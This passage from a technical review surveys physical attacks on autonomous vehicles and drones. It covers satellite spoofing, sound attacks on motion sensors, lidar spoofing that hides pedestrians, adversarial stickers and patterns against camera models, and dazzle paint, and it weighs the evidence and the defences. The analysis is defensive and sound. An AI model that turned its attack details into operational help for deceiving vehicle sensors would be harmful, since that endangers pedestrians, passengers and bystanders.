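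With these numbers, any false fix within about 3.9 metres of the prediction passes. This matters because the filter builds the prediction partly from earlier fixes. Once the filter accepts the fix at 103 metres, it moves its estimate to about 101.1 metres, and the next prediction starts from there. Because the check largely compares the receiver's new fixes with its earlier ones, it can catch a sudden jump but miss a gradual error, which shifts the estimate as it grows so that each new fix looks consistent with the last.

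Rejecting fixes also has a drawback, because without them the filter's uncertainty grows, which widens the range of fixes it would accept. Designers must decide in advance how long the drone may fly on prediction alone, and whether it should then trust the receiver again or land.

### Why a second position source did not settle it for cars

Robotaxis have a stronger check because they also match lidar scans to a stored map. A false satellite position should then disagree with the position from the lidar match, which radio signals cannot alter. For some years engineers regarded this kind of sensor fusion as a defence against spoofing.

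Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, tested that assumption on the localisation software in Baidu's Apollo. Most of the time, the other sensors corrected the position estimate. But the filter weights each source by its apparent certainty, and during some stretches of ordinary driving the lidar match became less certain and the satellite position dominated. False positions during those stretches could move the estimate far enough to put a car off the road or into oncoming traffic. Across six recorded drives, the researchers report success rates of at least 97% for forcing the car off the road and 91.3% for forcing it into oncoming traffic.

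They applied the false positions to recorded sensor data, so no real car left its lane, and Apollo has changed since 2020. But the weakness they found comes from how the filter weights its sources, not from a bug. A filter that relies most on whichever source looks most precise will sometimes rely on the false one. A defender should therefore examine how a fused system behaves when its second source is weakest, because average accuracy doesn't show what happens at those moments.

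### Authenticating satellite signals

In the ICAO presentation *Global Navigation Satellite Systems Radio Frequency Interference (GNSS RFI)*, Alnadaf concludes that no single solution is known to work in all cases and recommends combining signal authentication, better antennas and other means of navigation.

Signal authentication applies the message tag to satellites. A drone and its ground station can share a secret key, but a satellite broadcasts to everyone, and any receiver that held the key could forge messages. Europe's Galileo system therefore sends its navigation message with a tag and broadcasts the key that produced the tag only later. The receiver stores the message and checks it once the key arrives. By the time an attacker learns the key, receivers no longer accept new messages tagged with it. Each key is also mathematically linked to earlier ones, back to one that Galileo has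 digitally signed, so an attacker cannot invent a key. The receiver needs a roughly correct clock of its own to know whether a message arrived before its key became public.

Galileo has offered this service operationally since July 2025, free to receivers that support it. Airliners will have to wait for ICAO's standards, which Niknejad, in *ICAO EUR/NAT Briefing on GNSS RFI*, expects in 2029. Alnadaf (2026), in *Global Developments related to GNSS RFI*, places authentication in the period from 2030 onward. Drone makers do not need to wait for these standards. But most receivers combine Galileo with GPS, whose ordinary civil signal has no such tag, so the benefit depends on what the software does when the two disagree.

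The tag proves that the data came from a Galileo satellite but not that the signal arrived on time, and a receiver computes its position from arrival times. If someone receives genuine signals and rebroadcasts them, which is called *meaconing*, every tag still verifies but the measured distances are wrong. The receiver then computes the position of the rebroadcasting antenna and attributes the extra delay to its own clock. ICAO's classification of spoofing includes several such cases, some accidental, such as a repeater that leaks signals out of a building. A receiver with a good clock can detect a long delay but may not detect a short one. Authentication also does not protect against jamming.

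Message authentication is still worth having. A verified tag rules out one kind of forgery, in which the attacker generates a false satellite message. Other attacks then have to rely on real satellite signals.

### Antennas and stronger signals

Real satellite signals arrive from many directions across the sky, whereas false ones usually come from one transmitter near the horizon. An antenna with several elements can estimate a signal's direction by comparing how it reaches each element, then reduce sensitivity towards a suspicious source. This works against jamming, rebroadcast signals and forged signals because it relies on a signal's direction rather than its contents.

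An antenna array with N elements can suppress at most N − 1 sources, and the elements must be roughly ten centimetres apart, which suits a large delivery drone better than a small quadcopter. The most sophisticated class of attack in ICAO's scheme uses coordinated signals from different directions, which would make comparing signal directions less effective. Such an attack is much harder to carry out, so a directional antenna is probably the best single improvement to the receiver on a drone with room for one.

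Stronger satellite signals would help all users because they are harder to jam. Cockfield describes a test satellite from the company Xona, in a much lower orbit, whose navigation signals are about 100 times stronger than those of GPS. By the inverse-square rule, a given jammer would drown them out only within a tenth of the distance at which it drowns out GPS. However, a navigation service needs more than one satellite, and receivers can't tell from a signal's strength alone whether it is genuine.

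Buyers do not have to rely on a supplier's claims about how a receiver handles interference. *Jammertest* (2026) describes an annual open trial at Andøya in northern Norway, the largest of its kind, that exposes receivers to jamming and meaconing.

### Checking against motion, and flying without satellites

A spoofed receiver may report movement that the aircraft's other instruments contradict. EASA's list of signs for flight crews includes mismatched positions, an abnormal difference between ground speed and airspeed, clock shifts, and deviations between inertial and satellite positions. Software on a drone can make the same comparisons continuously. To catch a gradual error, it has to keep at least one estimate that it never corrects with satellite fixes, because a corrected estimate will follow the false position.

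Motion sensors can provide that estimate only briefly. A constant error *b* in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. If *b* is 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, the error is half a metre after 10 seconds, 18 metres after a minute and 1.8 km after ten minutes. An inertial check therefore detects sudden jumps in the reported position well but slow changes poorly, unless the sensors are much better than those on a small drone. Attackers can sometimes disturb gyroscopes and accelerometers as well.

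A camera provides a reference that does not drift in this way, as long as something recognisable is in view. In October 2026 the US Navy announced that a drone had performed mission tasks and landed on a moving ship without GPS or a pilot, using ordinary cameras and motion sensors. According to the Navy's own account in Seapower's *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026), the software recognises the ship's shape and predicts the rise and fall of the deck.

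The announcement omits the number of flights, the landing error and the weather conditions, and the Navy describes the software as ready for operational testing rather than for service. Landing also suits this method because the drone only has to know its position relative to a large object in view. Over open water or a uniform field, a camera has far fewer visible features to use. Even so, a delivery drone could use the same principle near its destination, where an error of a few metres matters most. Its operator would have to consider darkness, fog and images that mislead the software.

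### Detecting spoofing from the way a drone flies

Existing drones record how they move, so a detector that needed only those records would require no new hardware. Researchers at East Texas A&M University tested this with public data from 96 real flights, 42 normal and 54 under controlled spoofing. Harrison (2026), in *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones*, reports that the team compared eight models and set aside 22 whole flights for testing. The models used speed, direction and elapsed time, but no data from the GPS receiver.

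The best model, Chronos, was pretrained on large time-series datasets. Given ten consecutive readings, it scored 97.5% on a measure that combines the share of abnormal stretches it caught with the share of its alerts that were correct. Holding back entire flights for testing was good practice, because neighbouring readings from one flight are similar, and splitting them between training and test data would have made the test too easy.

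A larger share of alerts would be false in service, because more than half the flights in the dataset were spoofed, whereas most drones will rarely face an attack. Suppose a detector caught 97.5% of spoofed stretches and wrongly flagged 2.5% of normal ones. If one stretch in 1,000 were spoofed, only about one alert in 27 would be genuine. Requiring several alerts in a row would reduce false alarms but slow the response.

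A detector that relies on movement alone also can't reveal an attack until the drone reacts to the false position, and a gentle correction by the autopilot may look like any other. The dataset included both fixed and changing false positions, but nobody designed those attacks to evade this detector. The team has so far analysed only recorded flights and plans to run the check in the air next. For now, the method is a promising addition to the comparisons above but can't replace them.

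After spoofing is detected, the receiver also has to be reset properly. Niknejad warns that a receiver can appear normal after spoofing while false data remains in its memory, and that position errors can return hours later. Only a full power cycle or cold restart reliably clears the false data. A drone with no other way to navigate can hardly restart its receiver in flight, so the operator should at least do so before the next departure. Until then, the drone should also mark its reported position as unreliable. RNTF's *When GNSS degradation affects more than navigation* (2026) points out that automated drone traffic management depends on good position data, and that a false position from one aircraft can put others on a collision course.

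## False readings from motion sensors, lidar and radar

A drone that stops using its satellite receiver falls back on its motion sensors, and a robotaxi falls back largely on lidar. Researchers have produced false readings in both. They have disturbed motion sensors with sound from a few metres away at most, but have used laser light to hide a pedestrian from the lidar of a car 70 metres away.

### Motion sensors and sound

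The accelerometer in a small drone is a chip containing a tiny mass on a spring. When the drone accelerates, the mass lags behind, and the chip measures how far it has shifted:

acceleration = spring stiffness × displacement / mass

A drone's gyroscope keeps a small mass vibrating in one direction. When the drone rotates, the mass also moves sideways by an amount proportional to the speed of rotation. The gyroscope and the accelerometer both calculate the drone's movement from the displacement of a mass, so their readings are wrong if anything other than the drone's movement displaces it.

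*Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explains how sound can cause false readings from a drone's motion sensors. Any mass on a spring has a resonant frequency, at which small pushes build up into a large swing. Sound at that frequency shakes the sensor's mass even if the drone is still.

The shaking is much too fast to be real flight, but flight software can't ignore it on that basis because it reads the sensor only a few hundred times a second. A fast vibration sampled at such slow intervals looks like a slow one, just as a wheel on film can seem to turn slowly, so the readings look like those from a rocking drone.

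Son, Shin and colleagues exposed 15 types of gyroscope to sound in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015) and found that seven resonated. Datasheets were an unreliable guide to resonance. Three of the seven types had no resonant frequency listed, while five types that did have one listed showed no resonance in the test.

The team then built two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes and fixed a small speaker to each, ten centimetres from the chip. The first drone fell in all 20 trials, because its software turned the false rotation readings directly into motor commands, which swung between minimum and maximum. The second kept flying. Sound disturbed only its reading of heading, which its compass also measured.

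These flights provide little evidence about attacks from a distance. Sound pressure is inversely proportional to distance, so a speaker ten metres away must produce a hundred times the pressure of one ten centimetres away to have the same effect. Son and colleagues calculated that their speaker would have worked from about 17 centimetres and that a far more powerful source might reach 37 metres, but they did not test the stronger source in flight.

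More than a decade later, the longest demonstrated range is still 7.7 metres. Xiao and colleagues add that an attacker must know the particular chip's resonant frequency, that the sound equipment is usually too bulky to carry, and that a fast drone is hard to keep in the beam. Some police and rescue drones, however, carry loudspeakers, and an attacker who took control of the speaker would already have a sound source close enough to the sensors.

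Electromagnetic interference rarely disturbs the motion-sensor chips directly. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the chips' moving parts, only micrometres across, are too small to pick up ordinary radio waves. The surrounding wiring is a better antenna. In 2023, researchers at KAIST, the Korean institute behind the 2015 drone tests, presented an attack on the channels that carry sensor readings to the flight controller. Such attacks generally need close range and precise alignment with the vulnerable part. The authentication tags described earlier would expose a corrupted reading, but the drone would still lose that reading.

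### Protecting motion sensors

A drone with several motion sensors that resonate at different frequencies can withstand an attack that uses a single tone. Different sensor models do not always resonate at different frequencies, however. Four of the vulnerable gyroscopes in the 2015 test came from one manufacturer and resonated in nearly the same range. The defense also fails if an attacker disturbs all the sensors at once, although that is presumably harder from a distance.

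Foam or a closed casing reduces the sound that reaches the chip. It can also trap heat, so designers have to test the whole assembly.

Reading the sensor at random intervals stops an attacker from shaping the false signal into a chosen movement, but Jeong and colleagues found that this defence also makes the drone easier to crash. Irregular timing spreads the false signal across the frequencies at which a drone really moves, so a filter that removes only fast vibration cannot remove it. Even the slight timing irregularity of an ordinary flight computer contributed to crashes. The team discovered this by comparing a simulation run entirely in software with one that included a real flight-control board, so a defender who tests only in software may miss the problem.

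Jeong's team instead trained a neural network to recover the true signal from the corrupted one without help from other sensors. They report that it worked in experiments that included physical sensors. Earlier recovery methods worked for only a few seconds and needed a sensor that the attack had not affected. The network is probably weakest against noise unlike the noise it was trained on, which an adaptive attacker would try to produce.

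### How lidar measures distance

The most common type of lidar fires laser pulses and times their return, as Guesmi and Shafique (2024) describe in *Navigating Threats*, a survey of attacks on lidar. The light travels out and back, so

distance = speed of light × return time / 2

A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has reflected off something 30 metres away, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. Repeating the measurement in many directions produces a *point cloud*, which a learned model uses to detect cars and people.

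A lidar treats a pulse it receives as an echo of one it sent, so an attacker who shines laser pulses into it can add points or replace the true ones. According to *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024), the lidar also treats a missing return as empty space. If an object's points disappear, the software has no data showing that anything was there.

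### What newer lidars changed

For years, researchers tested lidar spoofing almost entirely on one lidar model from 2016. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues studied nine models and overturned some assumptions that had favoured attackers and some that had favoured defenders.

One assumption was that an attacker could add only about 200 points, too few to resemble a nearby car, and so had to exploit a flaw in the detection model. The team added more than 6,000 points on the 2016 lidar and drew recognisable cars and people. Only about 2,000 points are needed to resemble a car just ahead. Defences that rely on fake objects having few points are therefore unsafe.

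Attack researchers had also assumed that they could make any lidar register a shape of their choosing. The team tested this on seven models, and it worked only on the one from 2016. Another old model fires two lasers at a time, so false points appear in pairs at equal distances. The five newer models either vary the timing of their pulses at random or send them in a coded pattern and ignore returns that lack it. Manufacturers added both features to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other, but they also hinder this attack.

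Random timing scatters the false points, by a few metres on some lidars and by more than 100 metres on others. To estimate the effect, Sato and colleagues inserted a false car into recorded driving data, with errors matching their measurements. Five detection models reported the car in 80% to 100% of cases without random timing, and in an average of 16% to 34% with it.

That protection depended heavily on the model that processed the sensor's data. The team also tested versions of one detector pretrained on other public datasets, and two of them still reported the false car 90% and 100% of the time on average. Those versions could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which helps them spot distant traffic but also means that a handful of stray points is enough to fake a car.

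Hiding an object takes less precision than adding one. The earlier hiding method relied on predicting when the lidar would fire, and it failed on every newer lidar model. The team instead flooded the lidar with pulses, which requires no such prediction and moves the true points to random distances. In an outdoor test, this hid five real cars from the detector in Baidu's Apollo for more than ten seconds.

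Coded pulses protected much better against attacks that hide objects than against attacks that add fake ones. On the coded lidar, only about 100 false points got through. That was enough for most detectors to report a car, so the coding reduced successful additions by only 3% on average. But displacing 100 of a real car's points leaves most of the car visible, so successful removals fell by 63%.

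### Hiding a pedestrian from a moving car

Most earlier experiments attacked a stationary lidar, and the few on moving vehicles mostly stayed at or below 5 km/h. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues had a human drive a car with a roof-mounted lidar along a private road at up to 60 km/h while a roadside device attacked the lidar from up to 110 metres away. They recorded whether detection software would have picked up a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane.

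They used one lidar with random timing and another with coded pulses, each with its own detector. For the coded lidar, they developed a new attack that relies on knowing when the lidar scans. The figures below show how often the detector missed the pedestrian when the car was under attack at 60 km/h and in runs without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Random timing, attacked | Random timing, no attack | Coded pulses, attacked | Coded pulses, no attack |
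| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

The effect is clear on the lidar with random timing. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, and it covers almost 17 metres in every second before braking begins. If its software first detected a pedestrian at 20 metres, the car could not stop in time.

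The result for coded pulses is weaker than the reported success rates suggest. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time whether or not anyone was attacking, so the 50% success rate reported at that range doesn't show that the attack had any effect. Farther out, the attack clearly worked. It also hid a stationary car from a coded lidar 12 metres away, with 98% success over 15 seconds. Coding therefore means an attacker needs more knowledge and equipment, but it no longer rules out hiding an object.

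The team also attacked a small vehicle while Autoware, an open-source driving system, was driving it. At 5 km/h, the vehicle ran into an inflatable car; without the attack, it had stopped seven metres short. At 15 km/h, it stopped before a nonexistent wall. The vehicle used an older lidar without random timing or coding. Whether a false object would make a robotaxi brake in traffic depends on the rest of its software. Zhang and colleagues think objects within five metres are still difficult to fake against modern sensors.

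No published test in this series used a newer lidar on a car driven at high speed by self-driving software. The road was straight and flat, the attackers knew the lidar's height in advance, and their equipment was expensive. Commercial robotaxis may also have protections that the researchers could not examine. Even so, the tests show that lidar attacks can work on a moving car.

### What lidar protections leave open

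Sato and colleagues regard newer lidars as essential and urge manufacturers to make the timing and codes less predictable. Eye safety limits how long the codes can be, because a longer code needs more pulses per measurement, which means either more laser energy reaching people's eyes or less energy per pulse and a shorter range. A second lidar offers limited extra protection, because manufacturers avoid overlapping scans that would interfere with each other, so a single lidar usually covers each area.

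The flood of pulses breaks the point cloud up into random noise, which the researchers think software could easily detect. Suzuki, Sato and colleagues addressed detection in *From Lab to Road* (2025). Software that recognises the noise can treat that direction as unreadable and at least slow the car down, which is much safer than treating the road as clear.

Mirrors avoid the timing and coding protections because they reflect the lidar's own light, which has the right timing and code. A lidar calculates positions as if its pulses travelled in a straight line, so a pulse that bounces off a mirror can make an object appear in the wrong place, and one deflected into the sky never comes back. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that flat mirrors could add and remove objects and, in simulation, caused Autoware to drive hazardously.

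False lidar readings can also mislead a robot about its own position. Robotaxis check their satellite positioning by matching lidar scans to a stored map, which relies on the scans being accurate. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes false laser returns that corrupted this matching, including on a real robot travelling a long distance.

Attackers can target lidar with electromagnetic interference instead of light. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that this interference can couple into the circuit that receives the laser pulses, the parts that steer the beam and the sensors that monitor the device, even after strict compatibility testing. Coded pulses cannot protect the beam steering or the monitoring sensors, so those depend on shielding and circuit design.

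### Radar

Radar measures distance with radio waves in much the same way. It also measures speed directly, because an echo from an approaching object returns at a slightly higher frequency. Like lidar, it relies on the assumption that the echo comes from its own signal. Sato and colleagues cite published attacks on vehicle sensors from 2016 and 2019. The 2019 attack falsified the distance reported by a millimetre-wave radar, the type used in cars.

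Because radar measures speed as well as distance, it has a check that most lidars lack. If an object appears to approach at 10 metres per second, its distance should shrink by 10 metres every second, so a false echo needs a speed that matches its change in distance. Varying the transmitted signal unpredictably makes echoes harder to forge. A careful forgery could still pass the speed check, and neither defence stops an attacker from overwhelming the radar with noise.

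Physical objects get past both protections because they reflect the radar's own signal. A metal reflector can produce a much stronger echo than its size suggests, and the decoys in Russian drone swarms rely on looking like armed drones on radar. Surfaces that absorb or deflect radio waves weaken a real object's echo.

Roads have many harmless objects that reflect radar, such as signs, bridges and drain covers, so many driver-assistance systems give little weight to stationary echoes. This makes them harder to fool with a piece of metal at the roadside, but slower to react to a stopped car.

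## Patterns and objects that mislead cameras

A printed pattern in view of an ordinary camera can be enough to make the robot's learned model misread the image, because the camera records light from the scene. An attacker trying to deceive a lidar or radar has to send it a signal or put up something that reflects the sensor's own signal.

Errors like this matter most in robots that rely mainly on cameras. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a review of 237 papers by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, notes that Tesla's driver-assistance systems deliberately omit lidar and radar, so they cannot use either to check a misread image.

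### Why a model misreads what a person reads correctly

A person who sees graffiti on a stop sign still knows what the sign is for, but a learned model has only the associations it formed in training. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy described these to RFE/RL as links between labels and colours, patterns, textures and gradients. Nothing in training makes the model rely on the features a person would use. As a result, a model that depends on very specific features can fail when something unexpected covers them, which the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab calls "brittleness".

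Small changes to many pixels can also add up. Imagine a simple model that multiplies every pixel value by a weight and sums the results to get a score. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1 and every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. Changing each value by 0.01, which a person would hardly notice, shifts the score by 0.001 per value. Random changes mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.06, but changes that all push the score the same way shift it by about 3, which could easily change the label. Real image models are far more complicated, but this kind of accumulation is a common explanation for their sensitivity to small changes.

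### The standard definition, and what it leaves out

The formal definition of an adversarial example limits the size of the change. Given an image *x* with the correct label *y*, the attacker looks for a change δ that will

maximise error(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where f is the model, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the limit. One common measure of size is the largest change to any single pixel value. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one.

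The limit keeps the correct answer the same. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) observe in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that swapping a stop sign for a yield sign would prove nothing, because "yield sign" would be the correct output.

The formula applies to an attacker who can edit the image itself. An attacker in the street can only alter objects, and Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list the difficulties this causes. The attacker does not control the background. A camera may not register very faint changes, and printers reproduce colours imperfectly. The viewing distance and angle change continuously as a vehicle approaches. A sign that is 100 pixels wide at 10 metres is 20 pixels wide at 50 metres, so it covers 400 pixels instead of 10,000 and most of the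 fine detail disappears. Chi, Msahli and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, add changes in lighting and misplaced stickers.

A physical pattern has to mislead the camera across a range of views, and a defender should ask what share of those views it worked in. Such patterns are usually visible. An adversarial patch is limited in area to part of the scene, but it can change the pixels it covers by any amount.

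### Four kinds of error

Published attacks on camera models aim at different errors, which affect a robot differently.

| Error | What the model reports | What the robot may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiding an object | No pedestrian where one is standing | Drive on |
| Making an object appear | A lane line or obstacle that does not exist | Steer or brake without cause |
| Changing a label | A speed limit in place of a stop sign | Fail to stop |
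| Shifting size or place | A box that is too small or off to one side | Misjudge the distance or direction |

A defence against one of these errors may not work against another. Lidar can detect a solid object that the camera model missed, but it cannot help a robot read a sign. The same errors can affect robot arms. Models that take written instructions may also respond to misleading text in the scene.

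### The altered stop signs

In the best-known demonstration of making a classifier mislabel an object, Eykholt's team put black and white stickers resembling graffiti on a real stop sign. They tested it on two sign classifiers they had built themselves. This was a white-box attack because they knew the classifiers' internals. The first classifier misread the sign as the speed limit the team intended in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Against the second, stickers succeeded in 80% of stationary tests and 87.5% of frames from the car.

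Lu and colleagues replied that a classifier was the wrong kind of model to test, because it labels a picture that already consists mostly of a sign. A vehicle needs a detector, which first has to find the sign in a wide view and draw a box around it. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos of the altered signs, and both found them about as well as unaltered signs.

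They offered several explanations. The original team had cropped each image to the sign and resized it before classification, which removes much of the effect of distance and angle that the test was meant to examine. Detectors also draw imprecise boxes, so the pattern is in a slightly different position each time it is labelled. And the classifiers worked on images of 32 by 32 pixels, where a few altered pixels have more effect.

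Lu and colleagues left open the possibility that detectors could be fooled, but said nobody had yet shown it. Soon afterward, in a later version of their paper, Eykholt and colleagues reported that they had extended their method to the YOLO detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), by other researchers, describes an attack that uses a sticker on the camera instead of the sign, so a defender should inspect the lens as well as the surroundings.

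The stop-sign experiment showed that a physical pattern can mislead a classifier even when the view changes. The experiment involved no driving software, so it didn't show that a self-driving car would run the stop sign. Even with 84.8% of frames misread, a car that saw the sign in 30 frames would read it correctly in four or five of them, and whether it stopped would depend on how its software combined the readings.

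Later work has done more to expand the range of attacks than to establish how well they work on commercial vehicles. Chi and colleagues reviewed more than 50 physical attacks, including patterns disguised as stains, altered traffic cones, projected images and lasers. They note that most of the strongest methods need white-box access to models that manufacturers keep secret. Researchers have since tested commercial sign-reading systems, whose undisclosed workings can make an attack much less effective than it was on a laboratory prototype.

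### Lane markings on a Tesla

The second well-known demonstration did involve a commercial product, Tesla's driver-assistance system Autopilot. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), from the Chinese technology company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, reported that stickers on the road made the software detect a lane marking that did not exist and steer the car into the oncoming lane.

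The researchers had at first found the lane recognition robust, according to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*. It coped well with broken and partly hidden lines, presumably because Tesla had trained it on many of them. But a model that can recognise a lane from a few worn fragments can also mistake a few stickers for a lane. The lidar detectors that recognised a distant car from ten points had the same weakness. KAIST course slides on a later academic paper co-written by Keen Lab researchers likewise describe the flaw as over-sensitivity to subtle stickers. They also show that the attackers had reverse-engineered the car's firmware, so a passer-by could not have improvised the attack.

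Tesla replied that this was not a real-world concern because a driver can easily override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. This is reasonable for a driver-assistance system with an attentive driver, but it doesn't apply to a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. The test also shows only what Autopilot could do in 2019, not how often it would have done so or how Tesla's current software would respond.

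Keen Lab also turned on the car's automatic wipers by showing its camera an altered image. Tesla objected that no driver would encounter the researchers' setup, a television placed directly in front of the windscreen. The objection is fair, and the consequences were trivial.

### Pulling a tracking drone towards its subject

Many consumer drones can follow a person and film them from a constant distance. Police forces and stalkers use similar drones. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) showed that a patterned umbrella could make such a drone fly towards the person holding it.

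The attack exploits the way these drones judge distance. When tracking begins, the software stores a reference picture of the person. In each new frame, a model draws a box around the best match, and the drone moves to keep the box centred and at its original size. A person's apparent height is inversely proportional to their distance, so a shrinking box normally means that they are walking away. If the pattern causes the model to draw the box around only part of the umbrella, the drone flies closer until the box is the right size again:

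final distance = starting distance × (height of the false box / height of the correct box)

A drone that starts 12 metres away and detects a box half the correct height will stop at 6 metres. If the false box keeps shrinking as the drone approaches, the drone does not stop.

The team from the University of California, Irvine, tested three commercial drones in ten flights each, without knowing how the drones' tracking software worked. The percentages measure how often the drone came within each distance.

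| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m, counted as a crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 80% |

Nine metres is close enough to catch a drone with a net, as the researchers did with the Mini 4 Pro. At half a metre, the person can hit the drone with the umbrella. The Mini 4 Pro's controller showed the tracking box shrinking onto a small part of the pattern, which confirmed the cause. At one point the drone was moving forward at 5 metres per second while descending at 2.5. At that speed it would cover 12 metres in just over two seconds, leaving an operator very little time to intervene.

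Ten flights per drone are enough to show that the effect is real, but too few to show how often it would occur. With six successes in ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The Mini 4 Pro never crashed, but its true crash rate could still be as high as one in four. Only one of the team's umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, and patterns optimised against one open-source tracking model transferred poorly to others.

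The paper's headline figure of 100% comes from a different experiment, in which the researchers knew the tracking model's internals and, for safety, a person carried the drone along the ground instead of letting it fly. The location and the tracked person were the same as in the footage used to develop the patterns. Starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 metres, so in some trials the drone was already within nine metres before the attack began. Some of the umbrellas drew the drone to within half a metre in every trial while others never did, which is more informative than the 100% figure.

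Xie and colleagues also tested existing defences that look for inconsistencies in the tracker's output. One, PercepGuard, checks whether the tracker's box moves over ten frames as a box around a pedestrian should. It caught 60.7% of the basic attacks but only 2.8% after the researchers redesigned the pattern to evade it. Another, VOGUES, compares the tracker's output with a separate object detector and with the person's pose. Its detection rate fell from 88.8% to 52.4% after a similar redesign, and an ordinary umbrella set it off 66.3% of the time, which would make it hard to use in the rain. The researchers tested these adaptive attacks on recorded video, not on the commercial drones. No umbrella has been shown both to evade such a defence and to draw in a commercial drone in flight.

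Adversarial training and certified defences, which aim to make models harder to fool, mostly address wrong labels, not shrunken bounding boxes. A simpler precaution would be for the drone to measure its distance from the person with a separate sensor and stay beyond a fixed limit, whatever the size of the box. The researchers suspect that the Mini 4 Pro avoided crashing because it checks the state of its tracking in some way that the two lighter drones do not. They informed the manufacturers before publishing.

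### Striped trucks in Ukraine

The paint on Russian trucks that RFE/RL reported in June 2026 is a much cruder measure than the umbrella. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes at least two designs, one with roughly straight zebra stripes and one with leaf-like swirls. Both cover even the wheels and tyres. The idea dates from 1917, when the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised "dazzle" patterns that made it harder for a submarine crew to judge a ship's course and speed through a periscope, although the ship remained easy to see.

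Todd Humphreys expects the paint to take the trucks "out of distribution", meaning outside the range of the images used to train the classifier. Retraining it would take thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, and the Russians could then change the paint. The second design may be an early sign of such changes.

This reasoning soundly explains why the paint could work, but it doesn't show that it does. An unfamiliar appearance makes an error more likely, not certain. Lu and colleagues' detectors hadn't been trained on altered stop signs either, yet they still recognised them. A striped truck keeps its wheels, outline and position on a road, which may be enough for a model to recognise it.

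The people closest to the fighting have offered opinions but no measurements. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, says the stripes will not prevent strikes in any way. He has an obvious reason to say so, but one of the Russian bloggers quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprinted France 24 article, also doubted that the paint would affect modern algorithms.

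The evidence is somewhat better for an earlier Russian measure. In 2023, crews began laying tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on a plane's wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise the plane. Moore gave no error rates, but was at least describing how models behave and had no incentive to praise Russian camouflage.

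The stripes also make a truck far more conspicuous to anyone watching the video, and Newdick suggests that developers could teach drones to look for the pattern, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like it. But Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, warned in the France 24 article that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag similar shapes, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle. Marijan also noted that thermal cameras detect heat from engines and bodies, which the stripes do not change.

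The stripes and the umbrella are both meant to make a model err, but only the umbrella's pattern is known to be *optimised*, meaning its designers computed it from a model's responses. Ordinary camouflage relies on human judgement and needs no access to the model. In tests on recorded video, Xie and colleagues' optimised patterns scored 53.6% on a strict measure of success, against 36.0% for an ordinary printed picture. When both the person and the location were new, the scores were 34.0% and 12.6%. Optimisation therefore helped considerably, though the ordinary picture also had some effect.

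Neither army has published a comparable test of the stripes, which would run the same detector on the same type of truck with and without the paint, at matching distances and in matching light, using both visible and thermal images.

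## How a sensing error becomes a wrong manoeuvre

Most of the attacks described so far count as successful once a sensor or a learned model produces a wrong output. Whether the robot then does anything dangerous depends on the software that uses that output. Zhang, Luo and colleagues, whose survey of 121 papers supplied the five-module description of a robot's software, devised the System Error Propagation Graph to work this out. An assessor can use the diagram to trace one false reading, step by step, to a collision, a needless stop or no effect.

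### Nodes, attributes and conditions

Each box in the graph represents an attack on a sensor, an error in some part of the software, or a physical outcome such as braking. Each arrow between boxes has a condition that must hold for the error to go further, such as "LiDAR dominates sensor fusion".

The 2023 review by Xu and colleagues mapped routes from sensors to actions, but it showed only which modules an error passed through. The newer graph also describes the error itself, mainly by four attributes.

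| Attribute | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | The attacker cannot control the error | A targeted error with considerable uncertainty | Exact and reliable control |
| Continuity | One frame only | Several frames, not consistently | Every frame |
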